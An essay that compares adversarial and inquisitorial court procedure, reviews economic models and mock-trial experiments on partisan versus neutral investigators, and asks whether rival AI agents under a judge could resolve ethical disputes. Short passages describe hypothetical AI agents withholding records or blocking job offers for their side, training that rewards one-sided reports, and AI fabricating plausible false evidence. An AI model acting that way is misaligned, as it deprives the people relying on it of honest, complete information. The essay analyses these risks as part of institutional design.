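# Adversarial Courts as a Model for AI Agents with Opposing Ethical Views

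## How adversarial courts work, and the argument drawn from them

In an adversarial court, the two sides of a dispute gather and present the evidence, and a neutral judge or jury decides between them. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, India and Pakistan use this procedure. France and Germany use inquisitorial procedure, in which an official, usually a judge, leads the inquiry for both sides. Lawyers have long argued over the merits of the two, and the comparison has recently appeared in writing about artificial intelligence. AI systems have begun to act for people who disagree about right and wrong. Some writers hope that a suitable institution could make good use of such systems when they argue for opposite views, much as a court does with lawyers who each argue only one side.

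### One robbery in two courts

Suppose a shopkeeper tells the police that a man threatened her and emptied the till. She identifies a neighbour, who says he spent the evening at his sister's flat.

In an American case, the two sides investigate separately. The police question the shopkeeper and pass their evidence to a prosecutor, who decides whether to charge the neighbour and then builds the case that he did it. The neighbour's lawyer builds the opposite case. She talks to the sister, looks for a camera that covered the street, and asks how the police came to show the shopkeeper his photograph. Monroe Freedman (1998) points out in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* that the American Bar Association's standards require her to do this work even if her client has privately admitted his guilt. One reason is that he may be mistaken about what the law counts as guilt. Neither side has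 to do the other's preparation, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that prosecutors must hand over material evidence that clears the defendant. If the police found a stranger's fingerprint on the till, the prosecutor would have to tell the defence.

At the trial the prosecutor calls the shopkeeper and questions her. The defence lawyer then cross-examines her, asking questions to test her evidence. The defence lawyer also calls the sister, and the prosecutor cross-examines her. The judge keeps order and rules on which evidence the jury may hear. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Legal Traditions*, a comparative guide from the research agency of the US federal courts, judges in adversarial systems stay out of the investigation and rarely question witnesses or suggest evidence. The jury decides on guilt using only what the two sides present. If neither lawyer brings the camera footage,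 the jurors cannot send for it. They usually will not hear a police officer repeat what an absent bystander told him either, because the defence could not test the bystander's word. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *Pathways to Justice* (2025) quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who described the advocates as putting weights into the scales, one after the other, and the judge as deciding which way the balance tilts.

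In Germany, the same robbery would in principle lead to a single inquiry. The police still do most of the investigating, but they work for a prosecutor, whom section 160 of the German Criminal Procedure Code requires to look for exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. Finding the sister is therefore the prosecutor's job too. Her statement goes into the dossier, the written file of the investigation, which is sent to the court. According to the encyclopedia entry *Criminal Procedure*, the presiding judge at the trial questions the neighbour first, if he is willing to speak, and then the witnesses and any experts. If a witness contradicts what she told the police, the judge asks her to explain. The prosecutor and defence lawyer ask their questions after the judge.

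Unlike an American court, the German court must also take all the evidence relevant to the decision on its own initiative, in order to establish the truth, under Section 244 of the code. If the file mentions a street camera and nobody has asked for the footage, the court has to ask. The defence can apply for more evidence, and the court may generally refuse only on grounds listed in the code, such as that the fact is irrelevant or already proved. The court may not go beyond the offence and the person named in the charge. A single professional judge decides most cases. In more serious ones, professional and lay judges deliberate together, and any finding against the defendant requires two thirds of the votes. If they convict, they must also write down which facts they consider proved, whereas an American jury ordinarily gives no reasons.

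The neighbour can defend himself in the German court too. As *Advantages and disadvantages of the adversarial system in criminal proceedings* explains, inquisitorial systems also give the accused a legal right to challenge the prosecution's evidence and present his own. The two procedures differ in who is responsible for establishing the facts. The Federal Judicial Center's guide says that defence counsel in inquisitorial trials generally may not question witnesses directly. That matches the French rules described in *Criminal Procedure*, an older text, but not German practice. In a contested German case, a defence lawyer can use the right to ask questions to much the same effect as an Anglo-American cross-examination.

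Real systems often mix the two. Scholars treat "adversarial" and "inquisitorial" as ideal types, which are useful for discussion but don't closely describe any country. Federal judges in the United States use a report compiled by an official when they pass sentence, which is an inquisitorial device. Italy adopted party-led criminal trials in 1989, with lawyers examining and cross-examining the witnesses. Yet the Italian prosecutor must still investigate facts that favour the suspect, the judge can still order more evidence if the case absolutely needs it, and, as Souresh notes, the prosecution can still appeal against an acquittal.

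Most American defendants never get the trial described above, which complicates any appeal to the track record of adversarial courts. Langbein (1979) argued that adversary procedure and its law of evidence had become so elaborate and expensive that the courts could hold a full jury trial in only a tiny fraction of serious cases. Plea bargains, in which the defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter sentence, settled the rest. Langbein held that Germany did without plea bargaining because its trials were simpler, but Germany now allows a limited form of it. Section 257c of the German code lets the court agree with the parties on a sentence, normally in exchange for a confession. They cannot bargain over the verdict, and the court must still establish the truth.

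### What "better" might mean

The claim that adversarial courts do better could mean that they convict the guilty and acquit the innocent more reliably. The stated aims of the two traditions fit this claim a little awkwardly. The inquisitorial trial sets out to establish what happened, while the adversarial trial sets out to resolve a dispute between accuser and accused and seeks the truth as far as the dispute requires. These aims don't settle which procedure gets the facts right more often, since a contest might uncover more than a direct search would. But the comparative literature doesn't clearly favor adversarial courts either. The abstract of *Accusatory System v Inquisitorial System* reports no more apparent injustice under inquisitorial procedure than under adversarial procedure, though an impression of injustice is much weaker evidence than a count of wrongful convictions. *Criminal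 Procedure* similarly concludes that the choice of procedural style matters much less to the quality of the process than scholars long assumed.

Many defenders of the adversary system care more about protection against official power. Freedman, for example, sees the system as a set of rights that guard the individual against the state. He illustrates the alternative with the trial of the "Gang of Four" in China. Ma Rongjie, the lawyer for Mao's widow Jiang Qing, explained afterwards that he and his colleagues had not investigated the case, called witnesses, cross-examined anyone or met their clients. In one of Freedman's less dramatic examples, defence lawyers in an American community kept pointing out that the prosecution in drug cases rested on the word of a single police officer. After four acquittals, the police began to back up their undercover purchases with hidden transmitters and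 marked money. The fierce defence of clients who may well have been guilty had improved how the police treated anyone they might suspect later.

The drug cases are good evidence that partisan defence can discipline officials, though they are anecdotes. Freedman's foreign comparisons prove less than he wants. They are with Cuba, communist Bulgaria, China and the Soviet Union, where the defence lawyer worked for the state. They show the value of a lawyer who really opposes the prosecution, but German procedure also allows for one.

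Another possible reason to have courts is that people bring their disputes to them and accept the result, even when they lose. Freedman argues that lawsuits give people with grievances an alternative to violence. He credits the courts with moving the American racial conflicts of the 1960s off the streets while giving most citizens a sense that justice was being done, but he offers no measurement of that sense. His argument is also more about people's willingness to bring a case than the loser's willingness to accept the verdict, which matters most here.

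These goods can conflict. Suppose the police find the shopkeeper's money in the neighbour's flat during an illegal search. American law doesn't allow that evidence to support a conviction, on the theory that this deters the police from breaking the rules. According to *Criminal Procedure*, German courts tend to admit it. The American rule may well protect citizens better, but in this case it makes the verdict less accurate. So even if American courts are better at protecting people from the state, that is no reason to think they find the right answer more often.

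### From lawyers to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions and also takes actions, such as sending messages, placing orders, requesting records or blocking a transaction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, just as a lawyer's principal is the client.

Two agents can come into conflict without either malfunctioning. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes a hypothetical labour department's AI that audits a company's hiring algorithm for disparate impact, meaning that the algorithm rejects one group of applicants at a higher rate than another. To add ethical views to this example, suppose the company believes that fair hiring means giving every applicant the same test and taking the best scores. The department believes that a fair procedure must not shut out a disadvantaged group, whatever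 the test measures. Each instructs its agent accordingly. Even if the agents agree on every number in the audit, the department's agent will still demand changes that the company's agent resists. Making both agents more loyal would not help, because the disagreement is between their principals. If nobody has the authority to decide between them, each agent can only keep acting on its own side's view, for instance by withholding records or blocking job offers.

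A court exists to settle standoffs like this one, and that is what makes the analogy attractive. Spelled out, the argument from courts to AI agents needs four premises:

1. Opposed advocates under a judge do better than one neutral arbiter, who investigates both sides and also decides.
2. They do so because of the structure they work in, and not because the advocates are virtuous.
3. The same structure would work on ethical disagreement.
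4. It would work with AI agents as the advocates, and people can build it for them.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the next. Much of the argument's appeal comes from the premise about structure, because nobody has a reliable way to certify that an AI system has good character. If courts get decent results from lawyers who only want to win, designers of an institution for AI agents might not need that certification. But if courts depend on lawyers' honesty and on habits they develop over a career, the designers would still have to find a way to establish the agents' character.

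The argument also depends on what "better" means in its opening premise. If it means more accurate, the argument extends to ethics only if there is something for an ethical verdict to be accurate about. If it means better protection against power, there only needs to be a power worth checking. If it means more readily accepted, that depends on the human principals, who have to live with losing. "One neutral arbiter" is also imprecise. Among real officials, a German judge comes closest, but even she works with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who can both question witnesses and ask for more evidence. A single AI system that investigated and decided alone would have neither, so comparing American with German courts is only a rough guide to how opposed AI advocates would fare against it.

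Evans and colleagues, all members of a Google research team called Paradigms of Intelligence, make the comparison with courts explicitly. In a March 2026 perspective piece, they argue mainly that advanced AI will grow as a society of many interacting minds, human and artificial, rather than as one giant mind. They think the usual method of training a model on human ratings of its answers resembles a parent correcting a child and cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, arguing that human societies rely less on individual virtue than on lasting institutions with defined roles. A courtroom functions because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and they argue that AI agents will need digital equivalents. They say governments in particular should have AI systems with distinct values built in, such as transparency,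 equity and due process, to check the AI systems of companies and of other branches of government, which would check them in return.

This clearly states the premise about structure and expresses a hope that people can build that structure for AI, but it does not defend the whole argument. In the hiring example, the department's AI audits the company's, but nobody acts as judge, so it remains open who would settle a dispute over the audit. Evans and colleagues' model is closer to the separation of powers than to a trial. They cite the American founders for the principle that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself, so the meaning of "better" that applies here is protection against power.

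Their evidence comes instead from a study that two of them conducted with other colleagues on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In that text the researchers found something like a conversation among several points of view, with questions and corrections between them. By priming and amplifying this conversation, they found that it helps to explain why the models do well on hard reasoning tasks. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made models more conversational.

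That result gives some support to the idea that disagreement improves reasoning, but very little to the idea of rival advocates. The voices belong to one model, which training rewarded for one thing. None of them has a client, so any of them can concede a point without letting anyone down. This looks more like a German judge weighing a case than two lawyers arguing before a jury, so one could just as well cite the study in favour of the single arbiter. The tasks also had correct answers, and people dispute whether ethical questions do. Evans and colleagues did not test courts or agents with opposed principals.

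The history of legal transplants casts doubt on the claim about slots. The drafters of Germany's code of 1877 admired English trials and gave the parties the option of examining and cross-examining witnesses themselves. According to *Criminal Procedure*, German lawyers have almost never used this option, and few know much about it. Italy's new trials were supposed to keep statements from the investigation out of the courtroom, but within a few years legislators and judges had let more and more of them back in. The entry attributes this to the traditions and attitudes of the lawyers involved, which shaped practice more than the text of the law did. AI agents have no professional tradition to unlearn, so they might be easier to fit to a new role than German lawyers were. But training gives a model its own habits, and an agent would bring those into whatever slot it filled.

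## Why two partisans might inform a judge better than one neutral investigator

The argument for modeling AI agents on courts assumes that two opposed advocates inform a judge better than one neutral investigator. Lawyers and economists have described three reasons this could be true, even though a neutral investigator has no client to protect, and so no reason to hide anything, and one investigation ought to be cheaper than two. The first concerns how people reason, the second what parties choose to reveal, and the third how to pay an investigator. Each rests on its own assumptions and can fail while the others hold.

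### Judging too early

The psychological argument comes from Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, and John Randall, a practising lawyer. In 1958 they presented the report of a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools on lawyers' responsibilities. They argued that an arbiter without advocates would have to build the best case for each side in turn and then decide between them. Building a case well takes some sympathy with it, so when she came to decide, she would have to distrust arguments that her own sympathy had produced. Fuller and Randall doubted that people could do this.

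They thought that a familiar pattern usually appears early and the arbiter settles on it. In the robbery described earlier, suppose the judge opens the file and reads that the shopkeeper identified the neighbour, who has an old conviction for theft. The judge needs a working theory to tell which evidence matters, but that theory also affects how she interprets the evidence. She starts to suspect that the sister's statement is meant to protect him and that the stranger's fingerprint on the till is a customer's. Even if she is neither lazy nor prejudiced, she pays more attention to evidence that fits her theory than to evidence against it, and her first guess becomes a conclusion without her noticing. Law and Border's *Adversary System* (2009), a set of teaching slides, adds pride as a cause, because an investigating judge becomes personally invested in her theory, while a jury only has to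 wait until both sides have finished.

When two advocates argue a case, the judge keeps hearing a second interpretation of it. As long as the defence lawyer argues that the fingerprint belongs to the robber, the judge will find it harder to dismiss as a customer's.

This is a fair worry about German trials, where the presiding judge questions the witnesses after the court has received the dossier. It applies less to investigation as a whole. American police can fix on the neighbour just as quickly as a German judge, and a trial months later doesn't prevent that. American procedure adds a defence lawyer who has to pursue the other theory, and a jury that has not yet formed a theory. An inquisitorial office could copy part of this by assigning a second official to argue against the first. Fuller and Randall's reasoning supports that arrangement almost as well as it supports partisan lawyers,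 since the benefit comes from somebody pressing the other theory to the end, not from that person's loyalty to a client. One could reply that an official without a client would give up sooner, but that claim about motivation needs its own argument. Fuller and Randall also based their psychological claims on professional experience, and psychologists only began to test those claims in the laboratory in the 1970s.

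### Opposed interests and hidden evidence

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, given that each party will hide whatever hurts its case. Their argument does not depend on premature judgement.

Suppose water comes through a shop's ceiling and reaches ten crates of stock, each worth $1,000. Six are wet and worthless, and four are dry. The shopkeeper sues the tenant upstairs. Both have seen every crate and can bring any of them to court, but neither can fake one. The judge is naive and treats whatever crates he sees as a fair sample of the stock. If only the shopkeeper appears, she brings the six wet crates and he awards her $10,000. If only the tenant appears, he brings the four dry ones and the judge awards nothing. If both appear, the judge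 sees all ten crates and awards the correct amount, $6,000.

A shrewder judge could manage with the shopkeeper alone. If he knows there were ten crates and she wants as much money as possible, he can assume any crate she left behind was dry. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about the facts at issue and the parties' preferences. On this argument, partisans are most useful to a weak judge. Even for a weak judge, competition is not generally enough, as a change to the example shows.

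If an insurer who is not in court will pay the award, the tenant has no reason to bring the dry crates. The naive judge then sees six wet ones and awards $10,000. Having two parties helps the judge only if they want opposite things.

The tenant also has to know the facts. If the shopkeeper keeps the crates in a locked storeroom, the tenant has nothing to show the judge. Courts deal with this through disclosure, the duty to give the other side relevant evidence before the hearing. An American prosecutor, for example, has to tell the defence about the stranger's fingerprint. Disclosure doesn't help if neither side has opened a crate, because neither knows what is in it.

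Finally, the evidence has to be hard to fake. If the shopkeeper can pour water over a dry crate, or hire an expert to call dry goods unsaleable, the judge may see conflicting evidence with no way to resolve it. A later paper, *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), is more encouraging. It models people who can mislead a decision maker but face a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. In this model, the only arrangement that is efficient, minimal and robust to collusion is to consult agents with opposed interests, in public and one after the other, which is roughly what a court does. This result depends on lying carrying a penalty, though.

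In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears from two opposing parties. He assumed that the lone investigator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties, and found that the adversarial procedure still does strictly better. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

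A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose the water came from either the tenant's bath or the rain, and that the two are equally likely. The tenant can inspect his own pipes, so he has an 80% chance of finding proof of the true cause, whichever it was. The shopkeeper has a 40% chance. Each shows the proof only if it helps their own case. If neither shows anything, the judge should rule against the tenant, because if the cause had been rain, he could probably have proved it. The judge is then wrong only when the cause was rain and the tenant failed to find proof, which happens in 10% of cases.

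A neutral arbiter whose chance of finding proof was the average of the parties' chances, 60%, would find nothing in 40% of cases. She would then have to guess and would be wrong half the time, so she would err in 20% of cases. She learns nothing about the cause from her own failure to find proof, whereas the judge learned quite a lot from the tenant's silence. If the two parties were equally well informed, the judge would learn nothing from their joint silence either, and in this simple version the advantage of using two partisans would disappear.

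The comparison depends heavily on how much searching the neutral investigator can do. If she could make both the tenant's and the shopkeeper's searches, and these succeeded or failed independently, she would miss the truth in only 12% of cases and err in 6%, which is better than the partisans do. Iossa and Palumbo (2002), in *Decision Rules and Information Provision*, likewise give their neutral investigator two independent attempts to find proof, and two partisans one each. A partisan who finds proof for the other side keeps quiet, so the judge learns the truth only if the side it favours finds the proof. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, the partisans leave the judge without proof in 40% of cases and the truthful investigator does so in 16%. They conclude that the investigator is better as long as nobody needs to keep watch on the judge.

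Iossa and Palumbo reach a different answer when the judge may be biased and the parties can appeal at their own expense. If a neutral investigator reports that she found nothing, the loser has little reason to think that an appeal would turn anything up. But if an opponent produces nothing, the loser may well suspect that the opponent is hiding something. The loser then has more reason to keep looking, which makes a judge who abused his position more likely to get caught. In this model, partisans reveal less evidence but provide protection against the judge, so Iossa and Palumbo favour them where the judge has wide discretion and favour a neutral investigator where strict rules bind him.

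Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' superior information against the neutral investigator's impartiality more statistically. Their adversarial court uses the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while their neutral investigator averages a sample. They find that neither method is always better, which is plausible because the accuracy of each depends on how the evidence is distributed. If valuations of the damaged stock are spread evenly between firm limits, the highest and lowest together give a very good estimate of the middle. If an occasional valuation is wildly off, they give a poor estimate, and the sample average is safer.

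### Paying an investigator by the decision

All of this assumes that someone looks for the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to motivate a searcher who doesn't care who wins when searching takes effort. A salaried official with a full docket gains little from one more search. Outsiders can verify the decision but not how hard she worked or what her evidence was worth, so a contract that rewards her for searching has to base her pay on the decision.

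Suppose a town can widen a road, close it to cars or leave it alone. There may be good grounds for widening it and, independently, good grounds for closing it. The town widens the road if evidence turns up only for widening, closes it if evidence turns up only for closing, and leaves it alone if evidence turns up for both or neither. Each search costs 1 and has a 0.3 chance of finding evidence.

The advocate for widening earns a prize only if the town widens the road, which requires her to find evidence and the advocate for closing to find none. The probability of that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the prize has to be 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.76, to make her search worthwhile. Since she collects it 21% of the time, her expected pay is 1. The two advocates together cost 2.0, the same as the two searches. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), which restates the model, gives the general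 formula for an advocate's prize as K/[x(1 − x)], where K is the cost of a search and x is its chance of success.

Now hire one neutral investigator and pay him a prize if the town either widens or closes the road. If he searches for only one side, he has a 0.3 chance of the prize. If he searches for both, he wins it when exactly one search succeeds, which has a probability of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The second search costs him another 1 but adds only 0.12 to his chance, because it sometimes cancels what the first one found. To make him do it, the prize has to be 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 8.33. He collects that 42% of the time, so the town expects to pay him 3.5 for work that costs him 2. In general his prize is K/[x(1 − 2x)], and the gap widens as searching gets more productive:

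| Chance that a search succeeds | Expected pay, two advocates | Expected pay, one neutral who searches both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.67 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | impossible |

At 0.5, the neutral has an even chance of the prize whether he searches once or twice, so no prize is big enough to make the second search worthwhile. Paying him when the road is left alone doesn't help either, since he can get that result by not searching at all.

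The table favors the neutral investigator because it assumes he commits to both searches before seeing any results. If he can see the first result before deciding whether to continue, no payment of this kind will make him always carry out both searches, whatever their chance of success. This is because he will continue after an empty first search only if changing the road pays more than leaving it alone, and after a successful one only if leaving it alone pays more. Paying more for one change than for the other doesn't solve this, because he would then have no reason to look for grounds for the change that pays less.

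The calculation for the advocates assumes that they cannot forge or conceal evidence. It also assumes that the town will act when only one side has found something, so the town cannot be too worried that the other side missed something. When nobody finds anything, leaving the road alone has to be the best choice, which holds if acting for the wrong side does more than twice as much harm as wrongly doing nothing. Finally, conflicting evidence has to lead to a separate middle option. Budgets and damages often have one, but a criminal verdict doesn't, so the model fits the robbery trial less well than the road decision.

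Timing can also destroy the advocates' advantage, as Beniers and colleagues show. Suppose the advocates have two periods to search. Once one announces a find, the other can no longer win her preferred decision, so she stops looking unless the town also pays her for the status quo. But paying for the status quo partly means paying people to do nothing. Suppose each side has good grounds with a probability of 0.6 and a period's search finds existing grounds half the time, so that the probability of a find in the first period is the 0.3 used above. The formulas imply that each advocate collects about 4.7 for searches that cost her 1.7 on average. If all finds stayed secret until the end, she would collect only 2.1.

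Beniers and colleagues recommend that the advocates take turns, so that the town can adjust the second advocate's pay based on what the first one found. Taking turns makes the decision slower or the search less thorough. They point out that a prosecution naturally follows this order, since the prosecutor needs evidence before there is any case against the suspect.

*Partisan Advocates* lets agents' pay depend on the information they provide as well as on the decision, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, also find that the adversarial rule always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. Yet they think the inquisitorial rule may be better overall, because the state then controls all the spending on investigation. Under the adversarial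 rule, a party's wealth limits what it can spend. Dewatripont and Tirole's town avoids this problem by paying both advocates itself, but opponents in an ordinary lawsuit cannot count on someone else paying their advocates.

### When a second advocate makes things worse

Dewatripont and Tirole's searchers mostly work for pay, whereas people with a strong ethical view already care what the judge decides. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) studied people of this kind in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. Their experts want to move the judge's belief in a particular direction whatever the truth is, even though nobody pays them according to the outcome. Each decides how much effort to put into finding evidence, then shows what helps and hides what hurts. They can't falsify evidence, but they sometimes find none, so when an expert shows nothing, the judge can't be sure whether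 they are hiding something.

Kartik and colleagues find that, under their assumptions, having an opponent makes each expert search less. In the leak case, suppose the tenant is the only person before the judge, the two causes are again equally likely, and the judge expects him to have a 60% chance of finding proof. If he stays silent, the judge puts the chance of rain at 29%. Proof of rain would raise that to 100%, so finding it is worth 71 percentage points to him. Now add a shopkeeper who has the same chance of proving that the bath leaked. If rain was the cause, she has no such proof, so she is silent as well. When both are silent, the judge puts the chance of rain at 50%, so the tenant's proof is worth only 50 points. He may therefore no longer find it worth paying for an inspection that he would have paid for when he was alone.

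The same thing happens to the shopkeeper, so the judge now hears from two people who each know less. Kartik and colleagues show that the judge may be better off with one biased expert, even when an expert with the opposite bias is available. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each expert's payoff rises in direct proportion to the judge's belief. A defendant who gains nothing until that belief crosses the line between conviction and acquittal could respond differently.

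This doesn't contradict Dewatripont and Tirole, since they let the decision maker promise rewards in advance and Kartik and colleagues don't. But it means one cannot apply a result about paid advocates to people who argue from conviction.

A strict duty to reveal everything could discourage a party from investigating at all. Xu and Suen (2012) find, in *Investment in Concealable Information*, that more freedom to conceal can lead to more information coming out. If the tenant had to reveal whatever he found, an inspection would raise the judge's belief in rain from 50% to 100% half the time and lower it to zero the other half. On average it would gain him nothing, so he wouldn't pay for it. Some freedom to hide bad results gives him a reason to inspect. Once the judge expects him to have inspected, she takes his silence as a sign of a bad result, so he gains less by hiding one.

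Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) separate the cost of disclosing evidence from the cost of concealing it. When disclosure is costly, adding another party, even an opposed one, can leave the judge worse off, because each party relies more on the others to disclose evidence. When concealment is costly, adding parties encourages disclosure. So a court that wants to benefit from opposed parties should keep the cost of presenting evidence low and penalise hiding it, although Xu and Suen's result is a reason not to make the penalties so heavy that nobody investigates.

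*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim, 2014) compares the accuracy of a judge who gathers her own evidence with that of one who relies on advocates. The advocates work harder, but which system is more accurate depends on the circumstances. In a related model of expert witnesses, Kim finds that letting the litigants choose their own experts can leave the court more uncertain and less accurate than a centralised arrangement would. These models don't support a general claim that two partisans inform a judge better than one neutral investigator.

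### A neutral AI that searches cheaply

Dewatripont and Tirole's mechanism depends most obviously on human effort. Searching takes their investigator effort, and nobody can check whether he did it. The town could tell a neutral AI to search both sides, and if a search takes a hundredth of the effort, the neutral's extra pay of 1.5 in the road example shrinks to 0.015. An AI's searches can also leave a log. The town could then reward the AI for doing both searches, whatever the decision, and the problem with using a neutral would largely disappear. A log does not prove that a search was any good, but it does give the town evidence that the search took place, which Dewatripont and Tirole's town lacks.

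Training could bring the problem back if the people who rate an AI's reports prefer ones that lead to a clear decision. A report that presents good evidence on both sides and recommends leaving the road alone would then score no better than one that found nothing, so training would favour a system that finds a strong case for one side and stops. Making searches easier would not help, because a second search would lower the expected score even if it took no effort. In the table above, a second search makes the prize less likely at any success rate over 0.5. Whether Dewatripont and Tirole's argument applies to a neutral AI therefore depends on what its trainers rewarded, and an instruction to be thorough may not undo that.

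Fuller and Randall's argument is about human minds, and it may or may not apply to AI systems. An AI system that reads a file in order could also settle on a theory early and interpret the rest to fit it. But its operators have remedies that don't require partisans and that a court can't use with a judge. They can run a copy that has never seen the first theory, or give several copies the same evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions.

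Milgrom and Roberts's result requires two parties who know the facts, want opposite things and can't easily fake evidence. It doesn't require the investigators to be tired or hasty. Some of the facts in the hiring dispute described earlier may not be in any file that a neutral AI could search. The company may know why it dropped an earlier version of its test, and the rejected applicants know what happened at their interviews. Either side would tell a neutral investigator whatever helped its own case. An opponent is useful for revealing facts that a party would rather hide, but only if the opponent knows them too. AI may also weaken the assumption that evidence is hard to fake, since a system that writes fluently can produce a plausible false document at almost no cost. The encouraging result about costly lies would then apply only if someone punished the lies.

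Iossa and Palumbo's argument about monitoring may apply best to AI agents, because it starts from a decision maker whom nobody fully trusts. Their neutral investigator searches no more than the partisans do, and she reports more of what she finds only because Iossa and Palumbo assume she is truthful. If the people building a neutral AI cannot verify that it treats both sides fairly, the company and the labour department each have a reason to check its rulings for mistakes.

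## What experiments and Mexico's reform show

In the economists' models, two partisans work better under some conditions and a neutral investigator under others, so the choice depends partly on how people behave in these roles. Psychologists at the University of North Carolina began to study this in the early 1970s by giving students mock cases. Mexico later replaced its inquisitorial criminal procedure with an adversarial one on different dates in different places, which let researchers make a much larger comparison, between districts that had changed and districts that had not.

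### One voice or two

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether hearing from two opposing speakers weakens a judge's prior belief that a defendant is guilty. They invented a tavern brawl in which a man responded to an assault with force, and asked college students whether he had acted in lawful self-defence. Fifty short statements gave the facts, half in his favour and half against him. The researchers led half the students to expect that he was guilty. Some students then heard all fifty statements from one speaker. Others heard the damaging statements from a student at a table marked "prosecution" and the favourable ones from another at a table marked "defense".

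Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, reports that the number of speakers made no significant difference to students who didn't already expect the man to be guilty. Those who did found him guilty significantly more often when one speaker read everything. The difference was largest when they had heard only the damaging statements. Everyone heard the same fifty facts, so the second speaker can't have helped by finding new evidence. Perhaps the students held back because they could see that someone else had yet to speak. The speakers only read out what the researchers had given them, so the benefit didn't depend on loyalty to a client either.

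Damaska, a comparative lawyer writing in 1975, accepted these results but denied that they showed which procedure is better at finding the truth. In a real trial, the judge must work out what happened from witnesses who may be mistaken or lying. The students received the facts ready-made and mainly had to decide whether the man's use of force was lawful. Damaska thought this was more like listening to closing speeches than hearing evidence. The researchers also had no independent standard for the correct verdict, so the students who stuck to their expectation of guilt may have been right. A procedure that makes judges slower to convict will convict fewer innocent people, but it may make more mistakes overall by acquitting more guilty ones.

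The students also only listened, however many speakers they heard. Fuller and Randall worried about judges who settle on a theory too early while investigating a case themselves. The experiment gave students a belief and didn't test whether they would form one through their own inquiry. It supports the narrower claim that people who already lean towards guilt resist that leaning better when a separate speaker presents the defence.

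Damaska also suspected that partisan lawyers distort evidence before it reaches the court. A witness who rehearses with a lawyer may fill gaps in his memory with what the lawyer hopes to hear, and later mistake these additions for memories. Two later experiments, with 52 and 51 student witnesses, supported him. The witnesses watched a film of a fight, spoke to a student playing either a partisan or a neutral lawyer, and testified a week after the film. In both experiments, those who had spoken to a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. The 1972 experiment could not have detected this kind of distortion, because the researchers had fixed all fifty facts in advance. The film also provided an independent record of events, which Damaska had pointed out that researchers lack when they try to check the verdicts of real trials.

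### Who searches hardest

In 1970 Freedman claimed that all the relevant facts are most likely to come out when each side has its own lawyer. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this claim on 104 first-year law students, who acted as lawyers in a case like the tavern brawl. Partisan students were told to advance one party's interests, and their pay depended partly on winning. Neutral students were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. Each student had five chances to buy facts, at a price that rose as they bought more, and then chose which ones to show the judge. The researchers set the share of a student's facts that favored a given side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

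Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when the facts were against their client. When just 25% of the facts helped the client, partisans bought 26 facts on average and neutral students bought about 20. The two groups did not differ significantly when the facts were balanced or favourable. Partisans with the strongest cases bought the fewest facts of any group, which makes sense because a lawyer who expects to win has little reason to keep paying for evidence.

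The extra searching did not give the judge more to go on. Pairs of lawyers showed the judge about 18 to 20 different facts between them, whether they were partisan or neutral, and the small differences could easily have been chance. Partisans showed almost nothing that hurt their own client. What changed was the mix of facts. The table gives the approximate share of the facts shown to the judge that favoured one party:

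| Share of the facts found that favoured the party | Both lawyers neutral | Partisan lawyer for the party, neutral opponent | Both lawyers partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

Suppose three quarters of the facts in the robbery case point to the neighbour's guilt. Two neutral lawyers would present the facts to the court in that proportion. Two partisan lawyers would make the case look closer, because the neighbour's lawyer would keep searching until she had a decent number of helpful facts. Lind and colleagues suggest that her extra searching could bring the court closer to the truth if the first facts found were unrepresentative and the full evidence was more balanced. But it helps the weaker side even when the first facts are representative. They were representative in the experiment, because the researchers had fixed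 the proportions, so the neutral pairs gave the judge the more accurate picture.

When a partisan faced a neutral opponent, the partisan's side always gained. German criminal trials come close to this arrangement, because the defence lawyer is partisan and the prosecutor has to look for evidence on both sides. A legal system may want to give defendants that advantage, but there is no similar reason to give it to the company in the hiring dispute. The company could gain it if its AI agent argued as a partisan while the labour department's agent disclosed all its evidence, whichever side it helped.

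Lind and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that partisans showed the judge slightly more evidence against their own clients when they faced another partisan. The researchers suspected that these students were so eager to win that they misread unfavourable facts as favourable ones, and questionnaire answers gave this some support. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, likewise concludes that lawyers quickly acquire a bias from their role that is hard to remove. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, describes the same effect on how legal actors interpret evidence and what they believe about their case. A judge therefore can't assume that an advocate privately knows where her own case is weak.

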